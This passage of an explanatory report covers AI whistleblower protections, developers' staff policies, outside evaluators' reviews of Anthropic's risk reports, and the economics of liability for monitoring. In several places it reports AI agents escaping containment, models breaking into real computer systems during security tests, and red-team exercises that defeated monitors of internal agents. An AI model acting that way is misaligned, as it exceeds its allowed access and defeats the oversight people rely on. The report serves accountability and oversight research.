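| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Yes, if she reports a possible breach of securities law | The same as for the attorney general |
| An outside evaluator | Not expressly | Only what the company has authorised her to share |
| The press | Not expressly | Public information and her own opinions |

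The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The engineer can therefore show the dashboard to her own lawyer before deciding what to do. She would be wise to take only what supports her report, because courts have less sympathy for employees who copy files in bulk. She should also leave out advice from the company's lawyers, because that advice is covered by the company's attorney-client privilege.

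If the engineer tells her manager, that can change the company's legal position as well as her own. SB 53's good-faith exception might protect the executive if he has never seen the dashboard, but he can hardly repeat the 95% figure in good faith once her warning reaches him. She keeps her protection even if the manager already knew about the problem, because the California Supreme Court held in 2023 that reporting a known violation is still a protected disclosure.

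Managers don't always act on such warnings. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty House Democrats sent to OpenAI on 29 October 2026. According to the letter, two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers took this account from the New York Times, and added that OpenAI hadn't mentioned the warnings when it answered their earlier questions in August. If the account is right, those executives would find it hard to argue that they sincerely believed OpenAI kept its experiments under constant oversight.

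An evaluator such as METR could probably interpret the dashboard better than most regulators could, but the engineer can safely share it only if her job and the evaluator's agreement with the company both allow it. Going to the press is even riskier. Frances Haugen took Facebook's internal research to journalists in 2021, but she also gave it to the SEC, and federal law protects whistleblowers who report to the SEC.

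People can warn the public without revealing records. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. He was due to testify to New York's city council on 5 October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). A general warning carries less legal risk than releasing internal records, but it gives outsiders nothing to compare with a particular safety statement.

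An anonymous remark can lead to an official request for records. An OpenAI staff member told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) quoted this in a letter asking OpenAI to list every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and done something unauthorised.

### What SB 53 gives employees

SB 53's strongest protections apply to a "covered employee", which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals at least one of the following:

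- The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.
- The developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules, which include the ban on materially false statements and a large developer's duty to follow its own framework.

The employee can report this information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, anyone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. The developer may not use a policy or contract to prevent the report, or retaliate against the employee for making it.

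Nobody yet knows how many employees SB 53's whistleblower protections cover. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, suggests that the definition of a covered employee could include everyone who works on information security, or only the part of a safety team that handles catastrophic risks. The protections would probably cover an engineer who runs the monitor for internal agents, but not a colleague in marketing who noticed the same discrepancy.

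The marketing colleague can rely on an older law, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or to the right people within the company. It also bars employers from adopting policies that prevent such reports, as LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) points out. Because SB 53 made certain false safety statements illegal, section 1102.5 now protects employees who report them. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have protected reports of "misstatements about the management of critical risks" directly, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

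Neither law generally covers contractors, although LawAI thinks some who work full-time for one company might persuade a court to treat them as employees. Developers often hire contractors to attack their models to find faults, so some of the people best placed to notice a false claim have the least protection.

SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to provide a reasonable way for covered employees to report concerns anonymously. An employee can use it with only a good-faith belief that there is a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. The developer then has two continuing duties:

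- It must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and on any action it has taken.
- It must share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone whom the report accuses.

Anonymity may not protect the employee much. If only six people can open the dashboard, the company has only six people to suspect, and LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly stop companies from trying to identify who made a report. Good faith is enough to use the hotline, but an employee who faces retaliation needs to have had reasonable cause to win a case. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argues that a good-faith standard would make the protections simpler, according to Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law*.

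SB 53 makes retaliation cases easier for employees to win. If a covered employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A court can block the retaliation while the case continues, and can order a losing developer to pay the employee's legal fees. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, LawAI reports, whereas a large developer can be fined $1 million for a false statement.

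A report to the attorney general may not correct the public record either. California's public-records law doesn't cover these reports, and the attorney general will publish only anonymised totals each year from 2027. The office also has to judge whether evidence such as a 60% coverage figure contradicts the company's framework. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* reported that the office planned to hire an AI expert, who would presumably help with this.

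### Securities law, EU rules and the proposed federal act

If the developer had also given investors the 95% figure, the engineer could report it to the SEC. The Dodd-Frank Act lets whistleblowers sue for reinstatement and double back pay if they suffer retaliation. They can also receive 10% to 30% of the money collected if their information leads to penalties above $1 million. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court limited the act's protection from retaliation to people who have reported to the SEC, so it wouldn't cover an engineer who had told only a manager.

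The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects internal reports of securities violations and certain kinds of fraud, but mainly at publicly traded companies. The engineer's rights would expand if her employer went public. Even private companies can't use confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting the SEC. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its exit agreements made employees give up whistleblower awards.

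The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers more people than California's laws do, including contractors, job applicants, former workers and relatives who might suffer retaliation. Anyone making a report must have reasonable grounds to believe that it concerns a breach of EU law in a field the directive lists, such as product safety or consumer protection. Since August 2026 the directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act. If a worker shows that they made a report and then suffered harm at work, the employer must prove that the harm was unconnected to the report.

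The directive also protects some disclosures to the press. A worker can generally go public if an authority fails to act within three months, or six in some cases. They can do so immediately if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger, or that reporting to the authority would lead to retaliation or achieve little. An engineer in Dublin could therefore have a legal defence for giving a journalist a dashboard that a colleague in California could be fired for sharing.

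In November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened an encrypted online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. People can use it anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can ask follow-up questions without learning who they are. The tool protects a reporter's identity, but protection from dismissal comes from the directive and national laws. Someone in California could probably use the tool too, but European employment rights may not cover them.

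No US federal law specifically protects people who report AI safety problems. Senator Chuck Grassley and a bipartisan group introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its health and labour committee. The committee had taken no recorded action by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley welcomed the support of 22 groups.

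The bill would protect people who warn Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and would entitle them to reinstatement and double back pay if their employer retaliated. It covers warnings about violations of federal law and about a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. Unlike SB 53, it sets no minimum number of deaths for that danger.

### When the contradiction breaks no law

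Suppose the engineer's dashboard instead shows that the medical chatbot from the earlier example gives unsafe advice twice as often as its system card states. The card accurately reports older tests, and the company has stopped advertising the figure and never cited it to investors, so leaving the card uncorrected is probably legal. The danger also isn't catastrophic as SB 53 defines the term.

In California, the company could probably dismiss the engineer for sending this dashboard to the attorney general, and might even be able to dismiss her for complaining to her manager, because section 1102.5 protects reports of illegal conduct, not of every misleading figure. She could still win a retaliation claim if she reasonably but mistakenly believed that leaving the card unchanged was illegal. This gives engineers a reason not to consult a lawyer, since one who learns that the company has done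 nothing illegal may lose the protection that a less careful colleague would have.

If the company put the old rate in a new advertisement, the engineer would have good reason to suspect a breach of consumer law, and section 1102.5 would protect her report. LawAI notes that New York already protects employees who report a risk of significant harm to even one person. A colleague in New York might therefore have protection even without the advertisement.

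SB 53 also excludes many serious harms that chatbots could contribute to, including a shooting on the scale of Tumbler Ridge. A reviewer who warned that OpenAI's criteria for calling the police were too strict wouldn't have been reporting a catastrophic risk under today's law. Section 1102.5 might have protected the reviewer for calling the police without permission, but only if the messages themselves gave reason to suspect a crime.

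### What developers promise their staff

Company policies can protect employees where the law doesn't, but company contracts can discourage them from using the rights they have. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreements also barred them from revealing that these terms existed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's shares, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it.

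OpenAI said it was removing some of the harshest terms and set up an anonymous hotline, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. It also released most former employees from their promises. That July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that other OpenAI agreements had required staff to get permission before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make lawful disclosures.

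Developers have since published different amounts about how staff can raise concerns:

| Developer | Published policy | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Raising Concerns Policy, October 2024 | Several internal channels, including an anonymous hotline, and a statement of employees' right to contact government agencies |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, October 2024 version | Anonymous reports of breaches of the policy, a route to the board if the report concerns the officer in charge, and a promise that non-disparagement clauses won't stop staff raising safety concerns publicly |
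| xAI | Risk management framework, August 2025 | A statement that employees can raise imminent threats to public safety with government agencies |
| Google and Meta | General codes of conduct | Bans on retaliation for reporting misconduct, with no specific rules for safety statements about AI |

Anthropic's promise would probably help the engineer with the coverage dashboard most, because a shortfall in promised monitoring could breach the company's framework. It is also the only policy in the table that explicitly covers public criticism, though allowing an employee to criticise a safety claim isn't the same as allowing her to publish the data behind it. xAI's statement would help her least, since a wrong coverage figure is rarely an imminent threat. None of these policies clearly promises to protect everyone who reports that a public statement conflicts with the company's data, whether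 or not the statement is illegal.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024 and soon became a leader there, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in a California state court on 9 June 2026. He alleges that xAI fired him for pressing it to make its chatbot Grok safer, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

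Kim says that xAI's owner, Elon Musk, expected the company to test its models properly, but that Kim's supervisor, co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored Musk's instructions and rejected Kim's proposals. He alleges that Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to give the company's leaders a presentation on safety. eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that xAI and SpaceX didn't immediately respond to requests for comment, and that no court had tested the claims when Kim sued.

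SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, so Kim has to rely on older California law. This may be why he claims in his complaint that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. If he had warned only that Grok was dangerous, section 1102.5 might not have protected him. The court may also have to decide whether the section covers warnings about violations that hadn't happened yet.

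If Kim can prove the timing, it supports his account, but it doesn't show why Ba dismissed him. xAI could respond with performance reviews or messages showing that Ba had decided earlier and for other reasons. The presentation might also show whether Kim was about to give the company's leaders test results that contradicted its public claims or was proposing future safeguards.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

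Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called their conduct a breach of trust but didn't publicly describe what each had done.

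The researchers deny that they shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, Constantin reports. They described their dismissals in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, and each has given a different account of what led to them:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job.
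- Balesni said OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring, and the letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material.
- Wang said that she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes.

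Balesni's and Wang's explanations come from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary Koch wrote with two other critics of the dismissals. It notes that two days before the dismissals, OpenAI signed the White House's voluntary safety accord and promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. That timing looks bad for OpenAI, but a company can support outside evaluation and still enforce rules about what its staff share.

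OpenAI reportedly acted after checking the researchers' personal phones and finding that they had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. OpenAI could have had a legitimate concern, because investigations of the break-in were already under way and deleting any chats about it might have destroyed evidence. But people also use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, and the setting doesn't prove that anyone shared a secret. With the messages gone, it is harder for either side to prove whether the researchers leaked anything.

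SB 53 offers little direct help to employees dismissed for talking to evaluators, because it doesn't list METR or Redwood as recipients. The three researchers would have a stronger case if they had also reported a suspected violation to their managers. They could then argue that this report contributed to their dismissal, and OpenAI would have to show that it would have dismissed them anyway for mishandling information.

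OpenAI had faced a similar dispute over Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom it dismissed in 2024. He said the company had objected to his contacts with outsiders, including a think tank. He said such conversations were normal at OpenAI, and several dozen former colleagues agreed, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI denied dismissing him for raising security concerns.

The House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. OpenAI might have to reveal confidential material to answer fully, but it could publish the rules it says the researchers broke. In Korbak's case, the most useful document would be his instructions for dealing with METR. If they clearly barred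 what he did, OpenAI's explanation would be much more convincing. If they were vague, other employees would have good reason to stop answering evaluators' questions.

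## What outside evaluators find in internal data

Evaluators depend on what a developer's staff will tell them and which records the developer lets them read. Anthropic has shown METR unpublished material behind its risk reports several times, and METR has published its conclusions. Outsiders can therefore learn what an evaluator who has seen unpublished material thinks of a developer's public account of its risks.

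### Anthropic's claims in August 2026

On 14 August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, as of July, as "low". The company argued that its models were probably not very good at doing harm covertly, and that any severe misalignment it didn't know about was unlikely to affect all of a model's behaviour. It also thought monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model misbehaved. The assessment covered an unreleased model, Model 2, which Anthropic's staff already used heavily, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

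Anthropic also said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company treats a doubling of the pace of progress as an early warning that models may soon be improving their successors faster than people can make them safe. It admitted that it was less confident that it was still below that point. One reason, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), was that models scored too close to the maximum on the company's best tests of research ability for those tests to measure further progress.

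The same post describes a correction that Anthropic made without outside help. After discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the company retroactively raised its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons.

### The October review of misalignment risk

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the first claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read only Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

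The outside evaluators' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on trust in Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Their reason for agreeing will therefore weaken as Anthropic builds more capable models, unless the safeguards improve too. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

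The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had removed from the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This suggests that the public report misled readers by omission, though it doesn't prove that any sentence in it was false. Anthropic may have had a good reason for the cuts, since a description of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. Outsiders can't judge how much the examples matter without seeing them.

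### The November reviews of the pace of research

METR had already reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research once, in May (METR, 2026). It agreed with the company's February conclusion that the risk was very low, but found the company's evidence inadequate. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. Part of the evidence was a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

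METR had far more access in the autumn. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They also learned when unreleased models had become available to most employees, so they could put those models on the same timeline as the public ones.

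METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. A combined score from many benchmarks had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, but other ways of analysing the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

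This estimate doesn't by itself contradict what Anthropic said in August, because it describes October and may also measure something different. If the old pace of research was 1, the new pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI would then make research about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and Anthropic could still truthfully say "less than twice". But SiliconANGLE quotes the threshold as a doubling "beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates", and a company that has gone from 1 to 2 may well have reached that.

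The private version of the August report is stronger evidence against the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic said publicly that progress had accelerated, but "not yet by a factor of 2", while its private central estimate was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

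In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But they thought that Anthropic might have crossed its early warning threshold by then, and that its report had understated the acceleration.

The August statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, so it would be unfair to call it false. But "not yet by a factor of 2" fits both 1.3 and 1.97, and a reader deciding how urgently to act would want to know which was closer. Anthropic also publicly admitted that it had become less confident, which helped a little.

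Some of the internal data could easily have misled people in the other direction. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. If someone had leaked only that figure, Anthropic would have seemed to be hiding an enormous acceleration. METR treated it as very loose evidence. Brinsa notes that an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

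On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended registration statement for its share listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Because its policy counts an expected speed-up as well as an observed one, the company could announce this without conceding that its August claim was wrong. METR's findings and the strict liability for errors in a registration statement may each have influenced the decision.

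### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's November assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether a finding depended on it. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

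Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could accelerate other AI developers. It refused a House of Commons committee's request for the full report. On 4 December, White, who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, told the committee that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

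The explanation is plausible for research methods, but the redactions also protect Anthropic from competitors and critics. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can tell how much each motive mattered.

### What evaluators need in order to find a contradiction

What an evaluator can find depends heavily on the kind of access it has.

| What the evaluator gets | What it can find | What it will probably miss |
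|---|---|---|
| The internal version of a report | Public claims that are stronger than the internal ones | Anything staff left out of both versions |
| Summary data and interviews | Mistakes in the company's estimates | Incidents that nobody counted |
| Raw transcripts | Incidents that the company's own search missed | Sessions that the company deleted or never stored |
| Permission to attack the monitor | Behaviour that the monitor fails to flag | How often that behaviour happens in real use |

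Preparing data for an outside evaluator can reveal errors before the evaluator reads it. On 30 July, Anthropic announced three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published by Anthropic, explains that this set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious. The error in the July count was apparently an honest mistake.

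Attacking a monitor tests whether an agent could evade it. METR's *Updates* describes two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which testers spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring of internal agents. Both found new vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its live systems, but METR hasn't verified this. The findings also bear on OpenAI's March announcement, because a monitor that reads 99.9% of coding sessions can still miss an agent that exploits its vulnerabilities.

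An evaluator can examine only what the company agrees to show it. Anthropic could refuse individual requests during the autumn assessment, and partway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion, so the cancellation doesn't show that the result would have embarrassed Anthropic. But Florida accuses OpenAI of breaking a promise about this kind of figure, and an evaluator with a right to the data could have established Anthropic's figure. Evaluators also need employees to speak freely, and employees may be less willing to do so since Tomek Korbak said OpenAI had dismissed him over his communication with METR.

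Companies' control over publication also varies. The four companies in METR's pilot assessment of February and March 2026 had no right to approve its industry-wide report, although METR said it hadn't designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. A company with a veto may influence the text without using it, because evaluators know about the veto.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It says it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Personal ties are another possible source of bias. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that METR works from a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and that some of its employees have close social ties to people at those companies. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from the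 audit. During the autumn work, one member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

METR reported weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in March and criticised the company's evidence on automated research in May, before Gyges wrote in September. It criticised Anthropic again in October and November. These criticisms suggest that METR is more independent than Gyges allows. But Gyges is right that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Unlike a bank supervisor, METR can't demand a record and can only report that it didn't get one. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

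People suing a developer might also want the evaluator's notes. US federal courts can order organisations outside a lawsuit to produce documents, and a confidentiality agreement doesn't automatically prevent this. Judges can limit such orders to protect trade secrets or avoid an undue burden. In *Cusumano v. Microsoft* (1998), a federal appeals court refused to make two business professors give Microsoft their confidential interviews with employees of its rival Netscape. An evaluator could argue for similar protection for its interviews with a developer's staff.

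The developer would usually have the underlying logs anyway, so the evaluator's notes would mainly help establish dates. If they showed that METR had warned a manager about a monitoring failure in August, the company could hardly claim in September that it didn't know. If lawyers hired the evaluator to prepare for a lawsuit, the notes might stay confidential, but the public would probably learn less from the review.

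### Auditors in Washington and Illinois

Outside scrutiny of AI companies is becoming more formal, though their commitments to it are voluntary. In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before there is agreement on what to measure.

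Anthropic has made some progress on its pledge. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". The company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and says evaluators should not hold shares in the companies they assess.

Starting in 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit, the first such requirement in any US state, according to Morrison Foerster.

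Either kind of audit could uncover a contradiction, but probably only in a limited set of claims. An auditor of internal controls would check whether the company runs a monitor and whether staff follow up on its alerts. An auditor in Illinois will presumably check the developer against its published safety framework. A competent auditor should notice if, as in the earlier example, a company monitors 60% of its agents' sessions after promising 95%. If the company gave the 95% figure only in a blog post, the auditor might never compare the two. An auditor might also overlook the error rate in a medical chatbot's system card for the same reason.

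A yearly audit could also miss a shortfall that lasted two months, unless the auditor asked for past figures and the company still had them. And developers write their own frameworks, so a company worried about the audit could make a commitment harder to check by replacing "95%" with "most".

### Whether the evidence should be public

Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, thinks companies' claims are too imprecise to verify, so talk of auditing is premature. She wants outside investigators to concentrate on producing evidence and to publish as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust that METR wasn't lying about what it saw, but they could use the evidence to reach their own conclusions on difficult scientific questions instead of relying on METR's judgement.

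She gives three reasons for publication. Competitors find it legally and socially hard to exchange detailed information in private, so they mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents. Scientists outside the industry could help set standards, and they have less to gain from moving fast than company employees do. Publication also lets people judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

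METR's November assessment fell well short of this ideal because readers had to take much of it on trust. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. METR itself didn't publish the prompts or code it used in its Hugging Face investigation.

Anthropic objects that published details would help competitors. It presents this commercial objection partly as a safety concern, which is consistent with its view that the industry should slow down. It also objects that some of the information would be useful to malicious actors. Sharing data privately with evaluators carries risks too, because every organisation that holds the data is another target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them use AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers tried to reach METR's internal data through a connection it had accidentally exposed. They failed, and METR believes they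 saw nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses.

Both objections apply much more strongly to training methods than to most monitoring data. A competitor couldn't build a better model by knowing what share of sessions a monitor examined, how many alerts staff read or when somebody first noticed a problem. Examples of what a monitor misses are more sensitive, but a company could publish them once it had fixed the weakness. Anthropic could do this with the examples that lowered METR's opinion of its monitoring.

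## Why liability can encourage or discourage monitoring

A company that monitors its models closely can fix faults before they hurt anyone, and so face fewer lawsuits. But some fixes fail, and the people who sue can then obtain records showing the company knew about the danger. Economists and legal scholars have studied when the benefit of preventing harm outweighs the risk of creating such records, mostly in research on consumer products, chemicals and corporate crime.

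### Liability as a reason to look

*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) compared strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes even if it was careful, with negligence, under which it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) reports Shavell's finding that strict liability leads companies to learn as much about their risks as is best for society. A company that will pay for the harm anyway gains nothing by staying ignorant, and knowing its risks helps it spend its safety budget well.

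Under negligence, a company has good reason to investigate if courts ask what care it would have taken after a sensible investigation. If courts consider only what the company actually knew, it can make its legal duty easier to meet by not investigating.

Shavell's model leaves out insurance and assumes that companies judge a gamble only by its average outcome. The strict-liability result also holds only if companies pay for the harm they cause. The legal scholar Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, objects that this wrongly assumes victims can get the information they need to win in court without relying on the company.

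### How records can increase liability

Wagner studied chemicals that may cause cancer or other illnesses decades after exposure. To win a lawsuit, a victim generally needs scientific research showing that the chemical can cause such an illness. The manufacturer is usually best placed to do that research, and if it does none, probably nobody else will. Wagner calls the resulting protection from liability "immunity for ignorance".

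She also describes a "penalty for knowledge". Some courts excuse a manufacturer that did the best testing available when it sold the product, but others don't, and the victim often chooses where to sue. Even in a favourable court, a manufacturer can't be sure how much testing is enough. If its testing falls slightly short, it loses the defence and the victim can use the test results against it. Regulators can add to the problem by demanding more tests from a company that reports a worrying result.

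Wagner limits this argument to harms that appear late and have many possible causes. Many AI cases are different because the people harmed can get evidence without the developer. Adam Raine's family had his conversations with ChatGPT, and Hugging Face discovered the break-in by OpenAI's agents without OpenAI's help. Wagner's argument fits better if, say, a chatbot slightly worsens depression in millions of users. No single family could show that from its own transcripts, but the developer might be able to show it from everyone's.

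Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, found a similar problem with crimes by employees. She assumed that employees weigh the gains from a crime against the risk of getting caught, and that the company is liable for their crimes however hard it tried to prevent them. Monitoring deters some crimes, but it also makes the authorities more likely to discover the rest and punish the company. If the second effect is larger, the company does better by monitoring less, and a bigger fine can lead it to monitor even less.

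Coffee (2022) describes critics of corporate criminal liability who think harsh penalties reduce monitoring by making it much more costly to discover and report a crime. Hamdani and Klement argue that penalties severe enough to destroy a firm, as happened to Arthur Andersen, might discourage monitoring within professional firms. Arlen and Kraakman (1997) noted that lawmakers were already reducing liability for companies that act to deter wrongdoing.

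Arlen's argument needs adjusting for AI. A developer can't deter an AI agent with the threat of dismissal or prison, so monitoring reduces harm mainly when the developer stops the agent in time or uses what it learns to fix the fault. If the developer does neither, it spends money on monitoring and only produces evidence that could be used against it.

### Testing when the company can keep quiet

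A duty to publish bad results can also discourage a company from looking for them. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) reached a result they call paradoxical: a seller will test and disclose if disclosure is voluntary, but may decline to test if the law makes disclosure mandatory.

The model assumes that testing is free. When sellers are allowed to keep results secret, customers suspect that a silent seller has tested its product and is hiding the result. Sellers with good results publish them to escape suspicion, then those with average results do the same, until only the worst are silent. Refusing to test doesn't help, because customers can't distinguish it from hiding a bad result. But if the law requires sellers to publish whatever they know, customers can take silence to mean that a seller hasn't tested, and a seller may prefer not to test.

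*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models companies whose testing costs differ. Customers don't know whether a silent company has tested, so one with bad results can hide among those that never tested. In the model, companies test more when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory.

An invented example that follows their formulas shows why. Suppose a company earns $25 million if customers know its product is harmless, $9 million if they know it is harmful, and $16 million if they think the two are equally likely. If disclosure is mandatory, a test gives the company an even chance of earning $25 million or $9 million. That averages $17 million, only $1 million more than the company would earn without testing.

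Now suppose disclosure is voluntary and half of all companies have tested. A third of the silent companies are hiding bad news, so customers trust silent companies less and each earns about $13.4 million. Testing gives a company an even chance of earning $25 million or $13.4 million, for an average of $19.2 million. The test is now worth $5.8 million, partly because the company can hide a bad result and partly because not testing has become less profitable.

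More testing doesn't necessarily leave customers better off, since they never see the bad results. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. The same holds under negligence, because companies in their model take the required care and never have to pay. Under strict liability, the disclosure rule makes no difference, since customers know they will be compensated for any harm.

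These results also depend on whether the authorities can find out what a company knows. Polinsky and Shavell assume the authorities sometimes can, for example by subpoena. AI developers face a mixture of the two rules. They can usually choose which failure rates to publish, which should encourage them to measure more, but several states require them to report critical safety incidents, which might make them less eager to find one.

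### A worked example

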